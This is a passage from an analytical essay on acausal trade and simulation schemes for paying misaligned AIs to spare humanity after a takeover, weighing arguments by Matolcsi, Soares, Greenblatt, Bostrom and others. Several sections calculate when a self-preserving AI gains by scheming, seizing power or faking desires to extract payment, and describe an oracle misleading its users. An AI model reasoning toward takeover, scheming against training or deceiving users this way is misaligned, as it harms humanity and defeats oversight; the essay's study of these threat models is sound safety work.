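But r × b is the civilization's whole budget, f, so this is the condition from the section on dividing the budget. In the table below, aligned civilizations have 1% of the measure and misaligned AIs have 99%. Each civilization spends 10,000 planets in total, and a real AI gives up one planet by sparing the humans.

| Simulations per civilization | Planets paid to each AI | Chance that the AI is in a simulation | Average gain, in planets | Average loss, in planets | Gain ÷ loss |
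|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 101 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 0.50 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 91% | 9.1 | 0.09 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.0098 | 101 |

Running more simulations changes the AI's belief from near certainty that it is real to near certainty that it is simulated, but doesn't improve the deal. Greenblatt adds that payers who could predict such an AI accurately without simulating it would do just as well, and wouldn't have to create minds that might suffer. Matolcsi thinks there is about a 50% chance that accurate prediction requires some kind of simulation anyway, in which case the two proposals are equivalent.

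The number of simulations does matter to an AI that ignores unlikely possibilities. If it disregarded anything with less than a 5% chance, it would refuse the offer in the first row and accept the others. A civilization can divide the same budget among many simulations with few extra resources, so Matolcsi sees no reason not to.

It also matters to an AI that cares only about its own survival. Matolcsi would ask more of this AI, which has little use for an extra planet but much to lose if the simulators switch it off. He would want it to build a successor aligned with humanity, hand over power to that successor, and have the successor protect it in return. An AI that did this in a simulation would be certain to survive. If it spared the humans but kept power, it would have a 50% chance of surviving, and if it refused to cooperate, it would have at most a 25% chance.

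Suppose a real AI that hands over power has a 99% chance of surviving under its successor. Handing over power is then better for the AI than keeping it and sparing the humans when

0.5 × s > 0.01 × (1 − s),

which means when s is above about 2%. With the measures in the table, one simulation per civilization wouldn't be enough to persuade this AI, but a hundred would.

Soares says an offer like this is a threat against an AI that cares about what happens to its copies. The AI would be better off if the copies were never created, and the simulators would have no reason to create them if the AI always refused. He expects a sensible AI to ignore such threats. Matolcsi says he isn't threatening anyone, and that he set the chances so that an AI always gains by being created.

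Their claims may be about different AIs. Suppose half of an AI's copies are in simulations and all the copies refuse. At most 62.5% of them survive, compared with 100% if nobody had run simulations. An AI that cares about the fraction of its copies that survive is worse off, but one that cares about the number of survivors gains, because the simulated copies would otherwise never have existed.

### Competing simulators

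Misaligned AIs could run simulations too. One commenter imagined an AI that wins and then, to reassure its younger self, simulates many young AIs in worlds just detailed enough to fool them. If aligned civilizations make up a small share p of the branches and run r simulations each, the AI would need about r × p / p′ simulations to lower its younger self's estimated chance of being in a human-run simulation to p′. If p is 1%, r is a million and p′ is 0.1%, it would need ten million.

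These simulations shouldn't affect a paperclip maximizer with linear values. Nothing it does in an unpaid simulation changes the number of real paperclips, so it can ignore those simulations and compare only the paid ones with the real world. Matolcsi points out that the real expense for a misaligned AI would be paying the simulated AIs and outbidding humanity. The commenter also doubts there would be an arms race, because an agent with a good decision theory would consider only the payments and each side's chance of winning.

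An AI that cares about its own survival is harder to predict. It could conquer the universe, simulate its own youth many times, and let every copy live forever. Matolcsi says he doesn't know how an AI would weigh that option against handing over power. Greenblatt expects many other simulators to make competing offers to such an AI, until none of them can get much from it in return for a small offer. Matolcsi now thinks his more ambitious request would probably fail, though he sees a small chance that humans would be the first simulators a young AI thinks of.

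The same openness to simulators could make an AI dangerous to its users. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* (2024) describes a hypothetical oracle, an AI built only to make predictions, that believes it is in a simulation and that the humans consulting it don't exist. It gives whatever answer suits the most likely simulators, even if this leads the humans into an unfair treaty with aliens. The post suggests that all possible simulators share an interest in having humans hand power to an AI that works out what possible simulators want and does it.

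Matolcsi's scheme therefore requires the AI to think of a successful human civilization before it thinks of other possible simulators. He expects that it will, because the descendants of a species that nearly died out have an obvious reason to simulate the moment of danger, and he doubts that many other explanations would seem as likely. He also acknowledges that an AI might dismiss the idea and refuse to give up a planet for simulators it can't see. He guesses that such an AI would be less likely to succeed at a takeover, but notes that some people who are very shrewd about politics and deception would never take a simulation argument seriously.

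## Paying in a form that many different AIs could use

A general-purpose settlement is a payment that AIs with many different goals could use. For example, when Matolcsi's simulators give an AI ten planets, they don't have to decide what to make from them. Payers could hand over raw resources, make things that serve several goals at once, or have their own AI pursue a compromise between many goals.

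### Handing over resources

The AI that the payers hope to influence is in another branch, so it can't collect its planets. Somebody in the payers' branch has to use them on its behalf, and the obvious candidate is a copy of the AI. A commenter in the forum discussion *Acausal trade confuses me. Is the following right?* points out that an agent is just a computer program, so paying it "may well mean running it".

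In the simulation scheme, the copy already exists, because it is the simulated AI that spared its humans. Payers who rely on prediction alone would have to create one, which requires the AI's code or a faithful sample of AIs like it. They no longer have to know what the AI wants, but they still have to know which AI to run, and a mismatch of 10 bits reduces the payment by the same factor whether it is made in planets or paperclips.

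Nor can two AIs with different goals use the same planet. The payers still need the lottery, or a large number of small payments.

Handing resources to a copy of the distant AI protects the payers from getting the details wrong. If they made paperclips for the AI themselves, they might choose the wrong alloy, or make them too small for the AI to count as paperclips. The copy wouldn't make those mistakes. The payers could instead build a trustee, a new AI with the same goal as the distant one, but they would need an exact statement of that goal, and with one they could make the right paperclips themselves.

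### Making one thing that serves several goals

*Acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2017) gives an example of an ideal trade. One agent likes staples and another likes green things, so both make green staples, and each gets nearly everything it wants. An agent that likes staples could make the same kind of trade with one that likes blue things, but an agent that likes green things could not make it with one that likes blue things.

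Bostrom (2014) gives a similar example in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*. Suppose you want the world to contain many duck-like things, but you aren't sure whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. If you pick one meaning at random, you have a 50% chance of filling the world with things of no value. An AI that valued both might devise something that walks and quacks reasonably well. Bostrom uses the term "utility diversification" for giving an AI a mixture of plausible goals instead of only one. He meant it for people who are unsure of their own values, but payers who are unsure of someone else's values have much the same choice.

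Suppose there are three equally common types of misaligned AI, one wanting paperclips, one gold obelisks and one corkscrews. The payers have 100 planets to spend, and they wrongly believe that two other types also exist. They pick one of the five types at random and spend all 100 planets on what it wants. Each real type has a 20% chance of being picked, so on average it gets 20 planets' worth of its favourite thing.

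The payers could instead make 100 planets of small gold corkscrews that can hold a few sheets of paper together. If each type values a planet of these at 30% of a planet of its favourite thing, each type gets the equivalent of 30 planets of its favourite thing, and the payers don't need to draw a type at random. The table shows results for other numbers.

| Types the payers draw from | Types that exist | Value of the shared object | Each real type gets from the lottery | Each real type gets from the shared object |
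|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 30% | 20 planets' worth | 30 planets' worth |
| 4 | 3 | 30% | 25 | 30 |
| 3 | 3 | 30% | 33 | 30 |
| 3 | 3 | 40% | 33 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 30% | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 5% | 10 | 5 |

The shared object is better for type i when

vᵢ > pᵢ,

where vᵢ is its value to that type as a fraction of the type's favourite thing, and pᵢ is the type's share of the payers' budget under the lottery. In the third row, the payers have dropped the two imaginary types, so the lottery matches the true shares and becomes slightly better than the shared object.

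A matched lottery also pays each type in proportion to what it gives up, which a shared object doesn't do. Suppose 80% of misaligned AIs want paperclips and two other types make up 10% each. The lottery gives the three types 80, 10 and 10 planets' worth, while the shared object gives each type 30. In the worked example from the earlier sections, a matched lottery pays every type 101 times what it gives up. The shared object would pay the rare types about 303 times what they give up and the paperclip maximizers only about 38 times, so every type would still accept. But if the lottery paid only twice what each type gives up, the shared object would pay the paperclip maximizers three quarters of what they give up, and they would refuse.

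In the fifth row, ten types each get 30% of what they would get if the payers spent everything on them. Those fractions add up to 300%, which is possible only if the same atoms serve several goals at once. If the goals have nothing in common, the payers can only divide each planet among them, so the fractions can't add up to more than 100%, and no settlement can beat a matched lottery for every type. Nobody knows how much the goals of misaligned AIs overlap.

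The payers also have to know something about each goal the object is supposed to serve, because they wouldn't give it a spiral shape if they had never thought of corkscrews. But knowing one feature that many of the AIs like might be enough. If most misaligned AIs liked gold, the payers could make gold spheres without knowing what shape any of them preferred.

A shared object has another advantage over the lottery if the AI is risk-averse, because it arrives for certain. If an AI values resources at their square root, 30 planets' worth for certain is worth about 5.5 to it, while a one-in-three chance of 100 is worth about 3.3. Splitting the budget equally among three types would do slightly better than the shared object, at about 5.8, but each share would shrink if there were more types.

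### Pursuing a compromise between many goals

The payers could also leave the search for overlaps to their own AI. They would give it a compromise utility function, a single score that puts some weight λᵢ on each type's utility function uᵢ:

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ.

Oesterheld (2017) proposed such a function in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, for a somewhat different purpose. He starts from a game that the writer Douglas Hofstadter invented, in which twenty people who think alike each choose in private whether to cooperate or defect. Anyone who cooperates gives every other player $2, and anyone who defects gets $5. A player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and only $5 if all defect. Hofstadter argued that you should cooperate, because people who think like you will probably choose as you do. He called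 this superrationality.

Oesterheld thinks agents across a large multiverse are playing a game like this. Some of them reason alike but want different things, and each can sometimes do a lot for the others' goals while giving up little of its own. Your helping the others is evidence that they help you. Oesterheld thinks you should even help agents who can do nothing for you, because your choice is also evidence about what agents who can help you will do.

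A misaligned AI that accepted this argument might spare its humans without any offer of payment. Human values would be among those in its compromise, and it could satisfy them by leaving just one planet alone. But the AI would have to think enough like the other cooperators for its choice to be evidence about theirs, whereas Matolcsi's payers need only predict what the AI does. The payers would also have to add a condition to Oesterheld's scheme, giving weight only to types of AI that spare their humans. Without that condition, they would pay regardless of what the AI did, like Soares's rock.

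Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, formalizes the idea as a bargaining problem. In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob, in another universe, has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her. Bob's returns diminish, so x units spent on his goal in one universe are worth √(2x) to him. If both spend everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. If instead Alice spends 2 units on Bob's goal and Bob spends 3 on hers, Alice gets 8 + 3 = 11 and Bob gets 2 + 2 = 4.

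Humans who want people to survive in every branch are in Bob's position. They value the first inhabited planet in a branch far more than the billionth, so a good compromise would include an inhabited planet even in branches that a paperclip maximizer controls.

### Choosing the weights

Treutlein shows that the cooperators must all maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities. Otherwise, another outcome would make at least one of them better off and none worse off. But the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Multiplying an AI's utilities by 100 doesn't change how it behaves, yet it gives the AI 100 times as much influence on the sum.

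One common fix scales each agent's utilities so that its best outcome scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Oesterheld objects that this can leave some agents worse off than with no compromise. Suppose one agent cares almost entirely about a state of the world that is rarely possible, and another cares only about whether the world is good or bad by its standards. Most decisions barely change the first agent's score but can move the second's from 0 to 1, so the compromise will nearly always serve the second. An AI that loses by the compromise, as the first agent does, has no reason to spare anyone in return. Treutlein raises the same objection to a more sophisticated method that equalizes the variance of the utilities.

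Maximizing a weighted sum works less well when values are linear, meaning that twice as much of a good is worth twice as much. Oesterheld imagines three people with linear values who share strawberry and vanilla cake and like the flavours to different degrees. Whatever the weights, the sum is highest when one person gets all the strawberry and one person gets all the vanilla, so unless there is a tie, somebody gets no cake. Similarly, a payer's AI that maximized a weighted sum for three linear types with nothing in common would give all 100 planets to one of them. The other two would get nothing in any branch, whereas a lottery would give each of them something in some branches.

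Treutlein suggests choosing the outcome directly, with a rule such as the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains. If each of the three types gets a third of the 100 planets, the product is about 37,000. The product falls to 30,000 if they get 50, 30 and 20, and to zero if one type gets nothing. He thinks the rule could be a Schelling point, since it follows from plausible principles that distant agents might also accept.

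To apply any such rule, the payers have to know every type's goal and what each type would have without the deal. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* describes the ideal as a single function that reflects how values are distributed among all the cooperators. Estimating that distribution brings back the sampling problem, so the payers need to know more to compromise than to hand over planets.

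The parties also gain much less from the compromise if they doubt that they have partners. Treutlein looks at two types with equal resources, each of which can spend on the other's goal. If returns follow a square root, a type's gains from trade are roughly proportional to the square of the probability it assigns to other agents being of the other type, so a tenth of the probability gives about a hundredth of the gain. Armstrong calls this a double decrease, because there are fewer partners and each of them contributes less. With logarithmic returns, the gains fall more slowly.

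### A deal with every possible agent

The payers could avoid sampling by giving weight to every goal an agent could have, whether or not any agent has it. In another post in the *Acausal trade* series, Armstrong considers such a deal, which all possible agents would agree to before any of them existed. Each agent would then serve a mixture of everyone's goals, weighted by each goal's initial probability.

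Armstrong argues that an agent that already exists gains nothing by joining the deal. Suppose you learn that you had a 50% chance of being born with radically different values, which you now find stupid. You might have agreed beforehand to serve both sets of values. But you already exist with your current values, so you only lose by serving the other set. Armstrong compares the deal to insurance against not existing, which no one would want because anyone who could buy it already exists.

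Armstrong allows some exceptions. Joining may be worthwhile if a large network of agents enforces the deal, or if you might be a simulation that somebody is running to settle the terms. You also have a reason to trade with agents in the other worlds if those worlds are real and you care about what happens in them, but he regards this as ordinary acausal trade.

The payers have a further reason to leave out agents that exist nowhere, since such agents have no humans to spare.

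### An AI built to be easy to pay

So far, the payers have had to work around whatever goals an AI happens to have. Bostrom's paper suggests that developers could make this easier in advance. If they are about to build a superintelligent AI and fear they will fail to give it the right values, they could make it want to please other AIs elsewhere in the multiverse, in the hope that some of those are friendly to humans. Bostrom calls this fallback a Hail Mary.

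One way to do this is with a porous value. An AI with a porous value cares about what happens across an enormous volume, but satisfying that value in any one place takes very few resources. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants at least one "cookie" in every region the size of the observable universe, where a cookie might be a particular one-megabyte file. The AI can't make cookies in other regions, but the AIs there can make them in exchange for some influence over what it does in its own region.

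This is close to Matolcsi's bargain, with the foreign AIs paying. Bostrom notes that a distant AI that wanted to help the people of Earth would know nothing about them individually, but could pay the local AI to look after them.

The developers would combine the cookies with whatever main goal they tried to give the AI. For a main utility U₁ that isn't negative, Bostrom's formula is, apart from a tiny extra term,

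U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂).

U₂ is the fraction of foreign AIs that have made a cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter. The formula still works if the developers specify the main goal, U₁, incorrectly, so that U₁ counts paperclips.

Bostrom supposes that γ is 0.1 and that the AI controls 10¹¹ galaxies. He says it would give up 10⁹ of them to get another 1% of the foreign AIs to make a cookie, but 0.1 × 0.01 is 0.001, so it should give up only about 10⁸. He then assumes that the foreign AIs capture 1% of the gain, that 1% of them care about humans at all, and that human-friendly values have 1% of the influence within those AIs. Humanity would then get a thousand galaxies by his figures, or a hundred after the correction, which is still far more than one planet.

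A porous value would make the payers' task far easier. If aligned civilizations ran 1% of all the AIs that count, and each made a cookie only for an AI that spared its humans, their cookies would be worth a thousandth of everything the AI has. In the worked example, the AI gives up one hundred-millionth of what it has to spare the humans, so it would receive 100,000 times what it gave up, and each civilization would have made only one small file. The payers wouldn't have to know exactly which file the AI wanted, because they could make many different ones. Bostrom says a superintelligence could easily make a septillion different cookies (10²⁴) if each took no more resources than a floppy disk. At 20 grams apiece, that many floppy disks would weigh about a quarter as much as the Moon.

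Bostrom sees several ways for this to go wrong:

- If enough AIs have porous values, somebody will make nearly every kind of cookie anyway, and an AI that gets its cookies for free has no reason to give anything in return. He would add an exclusivity clause, so that a cookie counts only if its maker made it in order to trade with that particular AI.
- Foreign AIs might make copies of themselves to get more influence. He would count only AIs that arose independently.
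- If a great many AIs make cookies, each gets so little influence that it barely covers the cost of a cookie. He would limit the AI's concern to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours.

Bostrom also explains why a cookie can't pick out AIs whose makers resembled humans. Suppose the cookie were the human genome. In a sparsely populated universe, probably no other species has that genome, so no foreign AI could make the cookie. In a crowded one, almost any genome you could write down is wanted by some AI, so a foreign AI could write one at random and expect some other AI to want it. This is the same as avturchin's argument about other people's mistakes, except that Bostrom would like the wrong guesses to fail.

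The larger obstacle is that somebody has to give the AI the porous value. Bostrom pictured programmers writing a utility function, but developers train today's language models and have no utility function to edit. They might train a model to want cookies and find that it wants something else. Payers in other branches also can't assume that a given AI's developers tried to give it the porous value.

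### Goals tied to one place or one group of people

A more flexible form of payment doesn't help with an AI that cares only about its own branch. Bostrom mentions a paperclip maximizer that might value only the paperclips it has made itself. It could perhaps be paid through a copy, if it thought of the copy as itself.

An AI can also care about the whole multiverse and still gain nothing from what distant payers make. Armstrong describes an AI that wants a network in which every node knows the name of every other node. Payers in another branch can't add to that network, because any nodes they build can't learn the names of the nodes already in it. Oesterheld describes an agent that wants at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, to exist somewhere. A second proof has no value to it. An AI that cares about an average, such as the average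 quality of all paperclips, may even be worse off if the payers make more paperclips.

The payers might be able to pay some of these AIs inside a simulation. Suppose an AI wants monuments on the planet where its makers built it, but doesn't know whether that planet is real. If the planet is simulated, the payers control it and can build as many monuments there as the AI wants. This doesn't work if the AI cares only about monuments on a real planet.

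Goals about particular people are harder to satisfy. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi worries that an AI trained on human data will have strong preferences about what should happen to the humans in its own world. The payers can't let it act on those preferences if that would take away the simulated humans' freedom. If the payers use actors or unconscious imitations instead, the AI may lose interest when it finds out.

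### Goals opposed to each other

Some AIs may want exactly what others want to prevent. Suppose 60% of misaligned AIs want as many paperclips as possible, 40% want as few as possible, and all of them spare their humans. The payers could subtract one claim from the other and make 20 planets' worth of paperclips instead of 60. In the worked example, the paperclip maximizers' payment would then fall from 101 to about 34 times what they give up. If the two groups were equally common, the payers would make no paperclips, and the maximizers would have no reason to cooperate.

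Oesterheld recommends that superrational cooperators stay out of evenly matched disputes. He quotes Toby Ord's point that charities for and against gun control could take some of the money that would offset the other side's spending and give it to a cause they both support. Ord's *Moral Trade* studies such exchanges, in which people with different moral views each think the trade makes the world better. The payers would likewise have to find something else that both groups of AIs want, if there is anything.

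An AI that wants as few paperclips as possible is also open to extortion. Armstrong says this is true only of goals with a "negative side", meaning that somebody far away can make things worse by the AI's standards. Payers would be threatening the AI if they made paperclips only to charge for stopping, but not if they made them to reward other AIs and made fewer when the paperclip haters cooperated.

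### Goals the payer finds abhorrent

Matolcsi's ten planets come with limits on torturing sentient beings, because an AI given planets unconditionally might do terrible things with them. He doesn't mind goals that are merely odd. If an AI wants to fill space with rats on heroin, he would treat it like a paperclip maximizer. But he thinks it plausible that an AI will want something that would make giving it ten planets an atrocity.

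He would promise such an AI a negotiation. If the AI follows the rules and spares the humans, the simulators will honestly try to find a deal that they consider morally acceptable and that the AI considers as good as getting its way on ten planets. For example, an AI that loves hunting foxes might get 30 planets instead of ten if it hunts only robot foxes that can't feel anything.

That works if the AI values hunting robot foxes at least a third as much as hunting real ones. If the harmless version is worth a fraction v of the original, the payers have to offer 10/v planets, so an AI that valued robot foxes at a tenth of real ones would need 100. Payers who simulate the AI could check its code to see whether it really dislikes robots that much, but payers who rely on prediction can't negotiate with it. They and the AI would each have to work out what terms they would have agreed on.

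Matolcsi would sometimes bargain for more than one planet. A total utilitarian has no interest in giving up several planets to save one, but might give up a lot to stop an AI from filling its whole universe with something horrible. The simulators could offer the AI quite a lot of the real universe in return for a guarantee that it will never do the things they most object to.

When Bostrom mixes extra goals into an AI, he also leaves out any that might be evil. A payer that does the same has nothing to offer an AI that wants suffering for its own sake and sees no value in an imitation of it. Matolcsi accepts that some AIs may be impossible to compromise with. Such an AI might conclude that cooperating won't get it what it wants, even if it is in a simulation, and so destroy the Earth.

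## Deciding which AIs qualify and whether payment is the best use of the knowledge

Even if payers know exactly what an AI wants, they still have to decide whether to pay it. They want to save people, so they should pay only AIs that spare their humans. A payment saves people only if the AI would have killed them without it.

### Paying only the AIs that comply

Suppose 1,000 misaligned AIs rule branches with the same total measure as the payers' branches, and the payers have 10,000 planets to spend, or ten per AI. Half the AIs would give up a planet to spare their humans if they were paid for it. The other half would kill their humans whatever anyone offered, perhaps because they care only about their own branch.

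If the payers give every AI ten planets, they save nobody, like Soares's rock. They do much better if they predict each AI's behavior and pay only the ones they expect to spare people.

| How the payers decide | Planets for each AI they pay | Average gain to an AI from sparing its humans | Planets that go to AIs that kill | Earths saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They pay every AI | 10 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
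| Their predictions are right 60% of the time | 20 | 4 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Their predictions are right 90% of the time | 20 | 16 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Their predictions are always right | 20 | 20 | 0 | 500 |

The third column is

(t − w) × g,

where g is the payment, t is the chance that an AI that spares its humans gets paid, and w is the chance that an AI that kills them gets paid. Giving AIs the benefit of the doubt can therefore ruin the offer. A payer that rewards 99% of the AIs that spare and 95% of those that kill almost never cheats a cooperative AI, but only 4% of its payment works as an incentive.

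Conditional payment helps most when money is short. If the budget covers 80% of what all the AIs would give up, an equal split offers each AI less than it would give up. But if only half of them would ever respond, the payers can pay only that half and offer each 1.6 times what it gives up.

Some of the AIs that spare their humans might have done so without payment, since, as Greenblatt mentions, an AI could be at least slightly kind. If 200 of the 500 cooperative AIs are like that, the 4,000 planets paid to them buy nothing, much as a carbon offset buys nothing if nobody was going to cut down the forest. To identify these AIs, the payers have to predict what each AI does when it expects an offer and when it doesn't. Excluding them would leave about 33 planets for each of the other 300, but it would also give slightly kind AIs a reason to get rid of their kindness. Payers with planets to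 spare should probably pay both groups.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* describes an idealized version of a conditional offer. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote programs that can read each other's code and play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player relative of Hofstadter's game. One of them, FairBot, cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because a result in logic called Löb's theorem lets each find the proof it needs. This works even if the two are written in different programming languages.

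A payer with a faithful copy of an AI could get fairly close to FairBot's position. But the AI doesn't have the payer's code, so it has to guess, at an awkward time, what the payer will do.

### When the AI has to choose

The AI makes most of its sacrifice around the time of its takeover. Greenblatt noted under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that it may not yet predict distant civilizations well at that point. If its choice doesn't depend on whether those civilizations really pay, they have no reason to pay, and if the AI realizes this, it has no reason to expect payment.

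In the worked example, the payment is 101 times what the AI gives up by sparing its humans, so an AI with linear values will spare them only if it thinks the chance of payment is above about 1%. If it guesses 50% whether or not the payers are sincere, it will spare its humans either way, and the payers can keep their planets. If it guesses 0.5% either way, it will kill its humans however sincere the payers are. Paying makes a difference only if real willingness to pay raises the AI's guess from below about 1% to above it.

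That may not take much skill. A young AI has read much of what humans have written, including discussions of this proposal, and can judge whether civilizations like the one that built it would follow through. Matolcsi says giving AIs this evidence was his main reason for writing the post. Greenblatt thinks a well-specified binding commitment from humanity could work, although it would protect people in other branches. The people who make the commitment are protected only if people in other branches make it too.

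The payers also face a timing problem, because they pay after the danger has passed. Matolcsi worries that in a million years, with his friends safe, he will look at ten good planets and decide the deal was never worth it, so he wanted to commit himself now. One commenter compared this to a child vowing to spend all his adult money on comic books, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that an adult would usually honour a solemn vow to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. The commenter answered that this fraction would mean more to future utilitarians than it does to people today, who get less and less out of each extra dollar.

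Others warned that a firm commitment to acausal trade could expose the payer to blackmail. Matolcsi settled for a weaker promise that, if humanity wins and nobody has found a serious new objection, he will remember how frightening it was not to know, argue for the payments, and if necessary spend a significant fraction of his own resources on them.

Soares doesn't think a vow should be what makes someone pay. He uses the puzzle of Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds you dying in the desert and takes you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him there. Soares would pay at the cash machine because when he imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. He expects some competent civilizations to pay for doomed branches by similar reasoning. The AI would then have to predict how such civilizations reason, and it wouldn't matter whether they had promised anything.

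Greenblatt also thinks commitments matter only under narrow assumptions. One is that the payers care less about other universes than about their own. Payers who care about both equally can pay when the time comes without committing beforehand.

### What the payments would encourage

Paying every AI the same amount for leaving some humans alive would reward one that kills nearly everyone as much as one that kills nobody. Matolcsi would therefore vary the payment. He would pay ten planets to an AI that leaves people alone, and reduce this in proportion to how many people it kills during the takeover. He would pay two planets to an AI that permanently leaves any human population alive and free, or that kills everyone physically but runs their uploaded minds, provided the uploads have experiences like those of the originals. An AI could earn ten more planets by improving the Earth in ways that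 he approves of and its inhabitants don't really mind.

These deductions could stop pointless killing after a takeover, but probably not killing that helps the AI win. Suppose the AI could end up with the 10¹¹ galaxies in Bostrom's example. A takeover method that raises its chance of success by one part in a trillion is then worth a tenth of a galaxy to it, far more than the ten planets it could lose. Matolcsi accepts that even an AI fully persuaded by his argument might use weapons of mass destruction to take over quickly.

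The payments could also encourage takeovers, because an AI that has the wrong values but lets its developers correct them gets nothing, while one that seizes the world and then behaves well gets paid. Matolcsi adds a rule to prevent this. If a highly capable simulated AI decides not to scheme and lets training align it, the simulators will save a copy from before its values changed, revive that copy outside the simulation, and reward it at least as well as an AI that takes over and hands power to an aligned successor.

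The rule could make a real difference to an AI that cares only about its own survival. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that it is in a simulation, and that having its values trained away in the real world would amount to death. If it doesn't scheme, it has a 50% chance of surviving. If it schemes and fails, assume it dies. If it succeeds, assume it hands over power and then survives with certainty in a simulation, or with a 99% chance in the real world. It should then scheme only if its chance of taking over is above about 50%. Without the rule, it should scheme even if that chance is tiny.

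An AI with linear values is much harder to deter. Suppose the payers give it as much for not scheming as for taking over and sparing its humans. In the worked example, that payment is worth about a millionth of a universe, and a successful takeover is worth a whole one. The AI should still try if it thinks its chance of success is above about one in a million. So the rule removes an extra reward for scheming but not the main one, which is the universe the AI could take.

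Paying AIs that choose not to scheme also means the payers owe more AIs. If nine AIs choose not to scheme for every one that takes over, and all of them get the same amount, the payment in the worked example falls from 101 times what a ruling AI gives up to about ten times. The payers must distinguish an AI that decided not to scheme from one that never considered it. If they reward only deliberate decisions, an AI could plan a takeover just to get credit for abandoning it.

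An AI might also try to get paid more. It gains nothing by replacing its paperclip goal with a more popular one, since the payers would then make something it doesn't currently want. But Matolcsi would pay more to an AI that loses more from a delay, and he would offer 30 planets instead of ten to the fox-hunting AI that has to accept robots instead of real foxes. A paperclip maximizer that passed for a fox hunter could therefore triple its payment.

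Payers who can read an AI's code might detect that it is only pretending to have a horrible desire. They would find it harder to deal with an AI that really gave itself such a desire in order to be paid not to act on it. They could base the payment on the values the AI had before it first considered the offer, but that would require a record of its development as well as its final code.

### Recreating the victims instead

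Soares asks why a civilization that knows enough to pay the right AI to spare its victims wouldn't use that knowledge to help the victims directly. It could run what he calls rescue simulations, in which the victims go on living in the payer's own branch. He doubts that working out which civilization to save is much harder than working out what to pay the AI that killed it.

Another commenter proposed a general version in which aligned civilizations would simulate many possible worlds, using quantum coins to choose among them, and look for people who are about to die from any cause. They would then take those people out of the simulation and let them live. This doesn't require any AI's agreement, so the civilizations don't have to predict whether an AI will comply.

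Recreating lost Earths can also take far fewer resources than paying AIs to spare them. Suppose a universe contains 10²² planets and aligned civilizations have 1% of the measure, so there are 99 lost Earths for each of them. Each civilization can replace its share with 99 planets. If an AI gives up one hundred-millionth of its universe by sparing the humans, as in the worked example, each civilization has to give AIs at least about 10¹⁶ planets to save the same number of Earths. The two methods take about the same resources only if an AI that spares the humans gives up no more than the planet they live on.

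Payment requires less knowledge than Soares suggests. Payers only have to get the mix of AI goals right, so they can protect people they know nothing about. To bring those people back, they would need to reproduce each person's memories and character. A simulated history can end in the right kind of AI without reproducing any of the actual victims.

A civilization that only wants more people to live good lives can ignore this, because people who never existed anywhere else can enjoy their lives just as much. It should usually prefer re-creation.

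Matolcsi doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed, and he says the moral concerns behind this aren't about producing as much happiness as possible. So he would pay five times as much for living people as for uploads. Greenblatt adds that people with ordinary moral views probably care about the real, unsimulated world. He thinks that on such views it is normal to rescue aliens who would have rescued you, but not good to run simulations to make up for their deaths.

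One commenter argued that this preference is hard to make consistent. Someone who wants at least one Earth to survive already gets that in a large enough multiverse, while someone who wants as many Earths as possible should keep building them rather than stop at one for each that an AI conquered. The commenter suspected that people feel they exist only once, even when they accept a theory on which they have many copies. Matolcsi thought this was probably right. He said he had become more sympathetic to total utilitarianism over the past year, but his common-sense intuitions still had far more than a hundred-millionth of the weight in his decisions.

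An anecdote from Soares suggests how strong those intuitions are. His friend tossed a quantum coin for a treat, lost, and mourned that a different person would get to eat it. If someone sees a version of himself who split off a moment ago as another person, he is unlikely to count a distant reconstruction as his own survival.

The case for paying the AI depends on whether a reconstruction continues the dead person's life. If it does, the AI's victims lose little by dying, and paying the AI is a wasteful way to help them. Otherwise, recreating the victims doesn't save them, and only changing what the AI does can.

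Soares also warns that if rescue in a distant branch doesn't feel real to you, payment in a distant branch may not feel real to the AI. This is a fair reason to doubt that every AI would accept payment. But people who care where a life goes on can still trade with an AI that doesn't care where its paperclips are, because they differ on this.

### Payees that are easier to identify

Greenblatt describes the payments as a kind of insurance. Suppose three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI, and each promises up to a thousandth of its future resources to save the others if it keeps control. Any planet that would have broken the promise gets no help. If a thousandth is enough for one planet to save both of the others, each planet's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%. If all three would fail for the same reason, the chance stays at 50%.

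Soares doubts that capable civilizations would join, since people don't share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumour. A civilization that can assess its own chances would look for a better policy. He suggests that if a small group of rogues within the civilization might launch an AI before it is ready, the civilization could offer to trade with that AI directly, because it can probably work out exactly what the AI would want.

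This AI is a much better candidate for payment than a random one from the multiverse. The civilization may have its code, or at least know the people and methods that would produce it. Paying it also takes few resources, because the payers win in most of the relevant branches. If the rogues succeed in 1% of them, the payers have 99 times the AI's measure, the reverse of the ratio in the worked example. To make up for a loss of one hundred-millionth of a universe, the payers need to give up only about one ten-billionth of their own, compared with about a millionth in the worked example.

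However, as with the odds of alignment, an estimate of 1% doesn't guarantee that the rogues succeed in 1% of branches. Paying these AIs also takes few resources only because so many nearby branches survived. If Earth fails in nearly every branch, hardly any nearby branches have survivors who could remember a near miss and pay for it.

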